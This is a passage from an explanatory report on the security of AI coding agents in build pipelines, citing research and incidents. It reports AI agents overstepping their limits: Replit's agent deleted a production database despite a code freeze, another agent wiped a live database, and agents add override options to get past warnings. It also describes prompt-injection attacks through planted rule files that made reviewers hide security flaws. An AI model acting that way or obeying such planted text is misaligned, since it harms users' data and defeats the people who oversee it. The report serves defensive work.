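The most serious weakness involves rule files such as CLAUDE.md, which an outsider can add or change in a pull request. When the workflow downloads the proposed code for the agent to review, the harness loads the rule file from that copy as trusted instructions. The outsider can therefore instruct the agent reviewing the pull request before anyone has accepted the change.

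In one scenario, the proposed code contained a security flaw, and the rule file told the reviewer that another team handled that kind of problem. Claude reported the flaw without the file but reported only unrelated issues with it.

Seven of the nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the planted rule files in both attacks that the researchers tried on each. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both. Six of the nine refused every comparable instruction in the text of a pull request or issue. Models have therefore become better at resisting text from strangers, but this helps less when the harness presents that text as the owner's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

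The read-only token stolen from a fork's `pull_request` job is of limited use in a public repository. Google's model key was more valuable, but the researchers could get it only after switching that workflow to `pull_request_target`, which public repositories now block by default.

### Why simulated tests missed these attacks

Isbarov and colleagues also ran matching tests in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, three existing benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of the 69 cases they compared, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of these, and the other two benchmarks missed all 14. AgentDojo also predicted success in eight cases that GitHub's real restrictions blocked.

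The simulators failed mainly because they lacked files that exist on a real runner. For example, GitHub's standard checkout step saves the repository token in the working copy, where an agent's commands may be able to read it. In a simulator, an agent can follow a planted instruction to look for the token and find nothing, so the benchmark records a failed attack.

The miss rates depend heavily on the choice of tests. The 69 cases combine only ten attack tasks with different models and jobs, and the researchers chose six of those tasks because they use features of a live runner. None of the three benchmarks was designed for pipelines. The comparison is good evidence that a team shouldn't rely on these benchmarks to approve a pipeline agent, but it doesn't show that they are poor tests of other agents.

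Live testing also identified a false alarm. One attack could move a release label to unreviewed code, and it worked five times from the repository owner's account. But the workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow requires.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to measure how much useful work each defence prevented.

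| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | |
| Don't save the repository token at checkout | 6 | 5 | Other keys, misled reviews and model costs |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Misled reviews and model costs |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 | Instructions in the pull request's text, and model costs |
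| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Outsiders get no automatic review, and rule files already merged still apply |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | The advice can still be wrong, and keys can still leak |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 2 | 4 | One misled review and model costs |
| These three plus trusted authors | 0 | 3 | Outsiders get no automatic review |

Not saving the token is an easy choice, because it takes one line in the workflow file and caused no lost tasks in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend that teams wanting automatic reviews of outside contributions start with the three defences combined. The figures for lost tasks are rough because they are based on only five tasks.

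Removing Markdown files protects only against rule files in that format. Some agents also load commands or tools from other kinds of files, and providers keep adding new kinds, so a team has to keep its list of files to remove up to date. Removing Markdown also prevents the agent from checking changes to the documentation.

The cost attack is hard to stop because the agent only has to do its normal job on a very long pull request. One such run cost about $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, so 100 would cost about $111, which is an annoyance for most companies but could matter to a volunteer project. Limiting the length of the text before the model reads it would reduce the cost of each run.

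GitInject didn't test GitHub Agentic Workflows. Judging by the design of Agentic Workflows, keeping keys outside the agent's container should prevent most of the credential thefts in the paper. GitHub also has a daily spending limit that can stop new runs, but neither measure protects the quality of a review.

### Approval before the run

GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve a run that an outside contributor has triggered. Isbarov and colleagues treat this as an alternative way of working and do not report a success rate for it. None of the attacks can work if the maintainer refuses, because the agent never starts, but an approved agent has the same access as before and the same text can mislead it.

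This protection depends on what the maintainer checks. For a pull request, a quick look for changed rule files and unusually long text would catch several of the tested attacks. But the contributor has to wait, and the team loses the overnight reviews that may have been its reason for using an agent. A team that chooses this approach shouldn't let another agent approve waiting runs.

### GitLab

GitLab offers similar ways to withhold secrets. A merge request from a fork normally runs in the fork's own project, without the main project's secrets. A team can mark a secret as protected, so only jobs on protected branches or tags receive it. These controls limit which secrets an agent can steal, but they don't determine which files its harness trusts.

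Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of their Claude Code attacks on GitLab, using a pipeline they had written. Each attack succeeded in all five runs when the instructions were in a rule file. The same instructions always failed in a merge request's description, as they had on GitHub. The researchers had put a GitLab token in the agent's job, so the test shows what can happen when a team gives an agent a token this way. It doesn't measure the security of GitLab's own agent, GitLab Duo.

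### Harmful changes that look legitimate

Suppose the shop lets an agent repair failing tests and open pull requests. A planted instruction or a mistake leads it to weaken a password check as part of a repair. The pull request has the right form, stays within the limit of one and contains no secret, so it passes the fixed checks. The second model may detect the weakened password check, but by default it is the same model that made the change.

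GitHub lists this among the remaining risks, since an agent can produce something that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation. More isolation wouldn't help, because proposing code is the agent's job. Catching a bad change then depends on review, and an automatic reviewer can also be misled. In GitInject's rule-file test, Claude's review stated that the flawed part of the code was handled appropriately, which would have given a maintainer less reason to check it.

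## The right to merge, release and change production

Deployment rights cover merging code, publishing releases, and changing systems that real users depend on. These steps usually affect more people and are harder to undo than proposing a change. For example, a pull request that weakens a password check harms no customer until someone merges it and deploys the new code.

### From a proposed change to live data

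Suppose the shop has eight developers and 20,000 customers, and publishes a small payment library that 500 other companies install.

| Step | Who a mistake can affect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Open a pull request | One or two reviewers | Close it |
| Merge it into the shared branch | The eight developers | Merge a second change that reverses the first |
| Publish the library | Up to 500 companies and their customers | Withdraw the version and publish a corrected one, though installed copies remain |
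| Deploy the shop's website | 20,000 customers | Deploy the previous version, often within minutes |
| Change a server or database | Everyone who depends on it | Recreate it from the old configuration, but without the data it held |
| Alter live data | Everyone whose records changed | Restore a backup and re-enter whatever happened since |

Undoing a step often repairs only part of the damage. Reversing a merge removes a leaked password from the current files but leaves it in the project's history. If a faulty version of a website charged customers twice, deploying the old version stops the double charges but doesn't refund anyone. Cline's corrected release didn't by itself remove the extra program from computers where it was already installed.

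If merged code is deployed automatically, anyone who can merge can also deploy. If each deployment also updates the structure of the database, they can alter live data too.

*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites the head of the hosting company Vercel as saying that agents trigger more than half of the company's roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. The total includes previews, which customers never see, so it doesn't show how often agents change production.

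### Protected branches and independent reviewers

The code-hosting service enforces rules on a protected branch. It can refuse direct pushes and merge a pull request only after the tests pass and enough people approve it. These rules apply however an agent phrases its command, but they may not apply to administrators, so an agent with an administrator's token might be able to skip them.

The required reviewer should be someone other than the author, but when an agent writes the code, it can be unclear who the author is. If the agent opens a pull request from its own account, the developer who assigned the task may be able to approve it, so that one person both requests and accepts the change. GitHub prevents this for its Copilot agent, and a team that uses other agents needs a similar rule.

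The team should also cancel an approval whenever new commits arrive, because an agent can push another change seconds after the reviewer has finished. Workflow files need a designated reviewer, since an agent that can edit them may be able to remove the tests its own code must pass.

### Deployment environments and separate accounts

A deployment environment is a named destination, such as "test" or "production", with its own secrets and rules. The pipeline service pauses any job that would deploy to production and withholds the production key until a required reviewer approves. The agent can write and test the change in an earlier job without having that key, provided nobody has also stored a copy in the repository's general secrets.

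An environment can also restrict which branches may deploy, but this depends on the service applying the restriction correctly. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) reports that in December 2025 GitHub fixed a flaw that made it check the restriction against a different branch from the one that supplied the workflow.

Putting test and production systems in separate cloud accounts gives stronger protection. An agent whose role exists only in the test account can delete everything there, but the cloud provider will refuse the same request in production. A wrong address in a settings file causes an error message instead of a lost database. The shop has to pay for a second set of systems and keep it similar enough to production for tests to be useful.

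### How renaming a database can delete it

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates cloud infrastructure from descriptions in text files. It keeps a record, called the state, of everything it has created, and identifies each resource by an address based on its type and name.

Suppose an agent tidies up the shop's configuration and renames the database from `orders_db` to `shop_orders`. The diff shows a few changed words. Terraform interprets them as follows:

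1. The state contains a database at the address `orders_db`.
2. The new configuration describes no database at that address, but it does describe one called `shop_orders`.
3. Terraform concludes that the team wants to remove the old database and create another.
4. Its plan is to delete the database with all the orders and create an empty one.

HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* confirms that this is the default behaviour. To keep the database, the agent has to record the rename in a "moved" block:

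```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.orders_db
  to   = aws_db_instance.shop_orders
}
```

Terraform then treats the existing database as belonging to the new address. IBM, which owns HashiCorp, warns that moving a resource into a different module (a group of configuration files) can cause the same downtime or data loss unless someone records the move in Terraform.

The danger is much easier to see in the plan than in the diff. In KodeKloud's course notes, a sample plan for a renamed network ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". A reviewer would probably notice that line after a single rename, but might miss one deletion among 200 other changes.

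*A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database* (Smith, 2026) describes this as the nightmare scenario of the founders of Encore, which sells an alternative way to manage infrastructure. The scenario is hypothetical but follows directly from Terraform's documented behaviour. On Encore's platform, removing a database's description doesn't delete the database, and a person has to confirm the deletion separately.

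A Terraform team can add a similar check to its pipeline. Terraform can export a plan in a machine-readable format, so a short script can stop any plan that deletes a database and send it to a person, without needing a model to judge whether the change looks safe.

### Planning and applying as separate rights

Terraform plans and applies changes in separate steps, so a team can easily let an agent plan changes but not apply them. The agent can edit the configuration and produce a plan using a role that can only read the cloud account. After a person approves the plan, a separate job with write access applies it.

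The job should apply the saved plan that the reviewer saw. A newly calculated plan may differ if the files or the cloud account have changed since the review. Saved plans can contain passwords and other private values, so the team has to restrict who can read them.

The read-only role matters because a planning command may also change data. In July 2026, an agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and the command erased a live database.

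### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service whose agent builds and runs software for users. tianpan.co's *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* recounts how Replit's agent deleted a production database with records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though the user had declared a code freeze and told it not to change anything without approval. The account is second-hand but links to press reports from the week of the incident.

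The agent's credentials gave it access to production and permitted every destructive command it ran. The freeze was only an instruction, so the database didn't block those commands. A protected branch wouldn't have helped either, because the agent changed the data directly instead of proposing code.

A separate development database with its own credentials would have prevented the loss. Replit later made this separation automatic and added a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation protects users better because it works even when they forget to choose that mode.

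### A live database used as a test copy, July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the second case to 28 July and quotes a Reddit post in which the developer said the agent wiped the entire database "within 10 mins". The developer was using Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to rework a personal website. According to Antipov, the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems unsupervised.

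The site used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through a series of recorded changes called migrations. Older versions of Prisma sometimes need a shadow database, a disposable copy in which to replay those changes. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of each run without asking for confirmation, because the contents aren't supposed to matter.

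The agent ran Prisma's comparison command, `prisma migrate diff`, and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their data, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables weren't recreated, even empty, because the old migrations didn't include them.

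The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to spend time repairing the site.

Giving the agent credentials only for a test database would have prevented this loss, because the same mistake would have erased only test data. A rule against well-known deletion commands could have missed the comparison command. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to recognise the live database's address in one of the command's options.

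Madden, who writes for Prisma, blames such losses mainly on tools that make destructive actions easy. He points out that when a warning stops an automated run, the error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. In another case he cites, an agent asked to change one field deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production.

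Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database and has no command for resetting a database. It also runs a migration only if the database is at the exact version Prisma planned it for. These changes would have prevented the July mistake, and they help developers who work without agents too. But Madden is promoting his company's product, and he admits that no tool can stop a program that holds the production key from connecting to the database directly.

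### Deletion protection and backups

Many cloud providers offer deletion protection, a setting that prevents a database from being deleted until someone turns the setting off. In the shop's rename example, the provider would reject the deletion even if a reviewer had approved the plan. The agent's role, and the role that applies its plans, must not be able to turn the protection off.

The provider's setting is safer than the similar one in Terraform's own files, which has traditionally worked only while those files still described the resource. Renaming a resource removes the description under the old name, which also removes the protection.

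Neither setting protects the tables inside a database. In the July case, Prisma emptied the tables but left the database in place, so deletion protection wouldn't have helped. A login that can't delete tables would have helped. Without one, the developer has to rely on backups.

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website. *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes Grigorev's post, which says that a Terraform command removed the production database behind his course platform, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The automated snapshots were gone as well. At PocketOS, one request removed both the database and the backups the customer could see.

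A team can avoid this by copying backups to a separate account where neither the agent nor the deployment job has any rights. A restore test every few months shows whether the copies work and how long recovery takes.

Restoring even a good backup loses the work done since it was made. If the shop receives 50 orders an hour and makes a backup every night, a deletion just before the next backup loses 1,200 orders. Continuous backups reduce this loss and let staff restore the database to a moment just before the mistake. But if an agent changes a few records and nobody notices for weeks, restoring the whole database would also discard weeks of legitimate orders, so staff have to compare old and new records and correct the damaged ones.

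### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, a team first gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for errors, and then increases the share. Suppose 1,000 customers an hour use the shop's checkout, a new version breaks it, and staff notice after half an hour. If everyone has the new version, about 500 customers can't pay. If only 5% have it, the number is about 25. The team may take longer to notice the problem when fewer customers are affected, which reduces the benefit somewhat.

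A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new deployment, so staff can disable a faulty feature quickly. But the right to change flags is also a right to change production, because an agent that can turn on an unfinished feature can affect every customer without merging anything.

paddo writes that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the last year, rather than anyone's pull request. Teams that roll out code gradually may still apply a configuration change everywhere at once. Gradual rollout also does little for a shared database. If the new version deletes a table that the old version needs, the other 95% of customers lose it too.

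### What an approval has to cover

A reviewer usually approves one thing, such as a workflow file or a command, but the resulting run may read many other files. Hossen argued in October 2026 that an approval should cover every repository file that the run is configured to read.

In Hossen's main example, a reviewer approves the file `deploy.yml`, which makes Terraform apply the configuration in another folder. The approval system stores a fingerprint of `deploy.yml`, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Someone then edits a different file to let the deployed program write to a storage area. The fingerprint of `deploy.yml` still matches, so the system accepts the run, and Terraform grants a permission that the reviewer never saw.

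An approval is sound in Hossen's sense if:

files the run is configured to read ⊆ files the approval covers

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. Hossen calls the files on the left the "authority set".

Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories to find out how often the gap arises. Of these, 542 changed a file that the approved run reads, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All of them were ordinary development work, not attacks. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen chose the repositories because their workflows rely on other files, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

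Some of these changes can weaken the approval process itself. In a local copy of one project, Hossen changed a single line to reduce the number of people who must approve a high-risk change from one to zero. A check on the approved policy file did not detect the change because the number was in a separate settings file.

The simplest remedy is to approve an exact commit and run only that commit. The approval covers every file in the repository, but any later commit needs a new one. For Terraform, a team can also approve the saved plan, which contains the configuration that produced it.

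A standing approval, such as a rule that lets an agent run a deployment command repeatedly, is harder to secure because it has to remain valid after some changes. Hossen suggests tying it to the files in the authority set, so that the approval ends when any of them changes. In the 20 repositories, this would have required a new approval on about one commit in ten.

Someone still has to list the files correctly. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code, running models available in June 2026, to do this. Their approval records covered all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the other three records were for a Terraform deployment and included none of the Terraform files, yet looked as complete as the rest. Hossen therefore recommends that the approval system take the list from the deployment tool or a reviewed file, and treat the agent's list only as a suggestion.

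Even an approved commit doesn't determine everything that will run. The job may download a newer package, use an action from another repository, or run against a cloud account that has changed. Hossen leaves these cases to other controls, such as pinning each package and action to an exact version.

In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) proposes a broader version of the same idea. An approval would apply to one exact state of the software and one version of the rules, and would expire after a set time. The system would recheck the approval immediately before the merge or deployment. If the shop's reviewer approves a change at 10:00 and the agent adds a commit at 10:05, a deployment at 10:10 would fail this check. Koch doesn't claim that the design has made production systems safer.

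### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon and the press disagree about how much coding agents contributed to several of the company's outages. The first, in December 2025, affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

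Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The company says the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

If an agent did choose to delete the environment, it could do so only because its role allowed it. Both accounts are consistent with this, which is the most important point for permissions. The agent may still have made a bad decision even if Amazon's explanation is right, but the Financial Times report doesn't show that a better model would have been a sufficient safeguard.

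The second dispute concerns outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon responded publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

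Internal Amazon documents described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 important systems, according to NDTV's account of a Business Insider report. Engineers working on these systems had to get two people to review each change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both statements could be true if the two-reviewer rule applied to everyone who changed these systems, whether or not they used AI tools.

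The same documents reportedly attribute an outage on 5 March, with 6.3 million lost orders, to a change that someone deployed without the formal approval process. This suggests that the company had an approval process but people could bypass it. These outages are therefore better evidence for enforcing approvals in the deployment system than for the claim that agents write dangerous code.

### The case for fewer human gates

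Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and the average pull request was 154% larger. If every change has to wait for human review, the delay may cancel out much of the time that agents save.

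*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company kept up by replacing part of its human review with automated review. Pull requests that reversed an earlier change also increased, but more slowly than pull requests overall.

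This is the best evidence here for giving agents more autonomy, because the company removed some human review without a visible rise in the share of changes it reversed. But reversals are a rough measure, since a security flaw may go unnoticed for months and developers often repair a faulty change instead of reversing it. The result also comes from one company.

Some companies want to remove human review entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Supporters of this approach see human review as the main obstacle to faster development and would rely on automated tests and other agents instead.

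Delaying a change can also cause harm. A security fix protects nobody while it waits for a reviewer, and attackers may already know about the flaw.

### The case for keeping a person in control

Tests and automatic reviewers can only use information that someone has supplied or that can be inferred from it. That information may not show that a customer depends on an old feature, or that the database in a settings file is live. A person may know these facts, and can also take responsibility for the decision. In the rename example, every test of the program could pass because the tests don't use the production database.

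Surveys give some support for caution. paddo cites a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, in which 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports another study, in which four in five organisations had experienced outages from AI code. Companies are also deploying much more AI code, so neither result shows that it fails more often per change. The surveys also don't compare changes that a person reviewed with changes that nobody reviewed.

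A required approval also doesn't guarantee that someone reads the change. *Level Up!* finds that heavier review work can tire developers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations and prominent developers in AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI use, and below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently developers who direct many agents at once.

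Reviewers also comment less on the code they do read. By June 2026, they left 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 54% fewer on other changes, than they had in early 2024, before agents were in use. The similar drops suggest that reviewers have less time for each line, though fewer comments could also mean better code.

Automated reviewers now do much of the code review. In the repositories studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by agents. Only about 30% of all agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded human review. The real share may be higher, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

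Review quickly becomes a weaker safeguard when many changes go unread. In the shop example, automatic deployment after a perfect review had a yearly bound of 8 repair hours. If 70% of the agent's faulty changes reached production unread, the average bound per failure would be 0.7 × 240 + 0.3 × 4 = 169 hours, or about 338 hours a year.

### Where a human gate is worth the delay

Because reviewers' time is limited, a team can reserve it for changes that are hard to undo. A wording change on the shop's website could go live after automated tests, because a gradual rollout limits how many customers see a mistake and staff can restore the old version within minutes. Deleting a table, publishing the payment library or widening a cloud role should wait for approval from a person, who needs to see the change's effect as well as the edited lines.

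The team must also keep an agent from choosing the easier route for itself. An agent that rates the risk of its own changes may label the database rename a tidy-up. The pipeline should choose the route based on facts it can check, such as whether the plan deletes a resource or the change touches workflow files and access rules.

Small website changes can contain serious security flaws, and an automatic reviewer may miss them. A shop that handles payments might therefore require human review for all checkout code, but not for its help pages.
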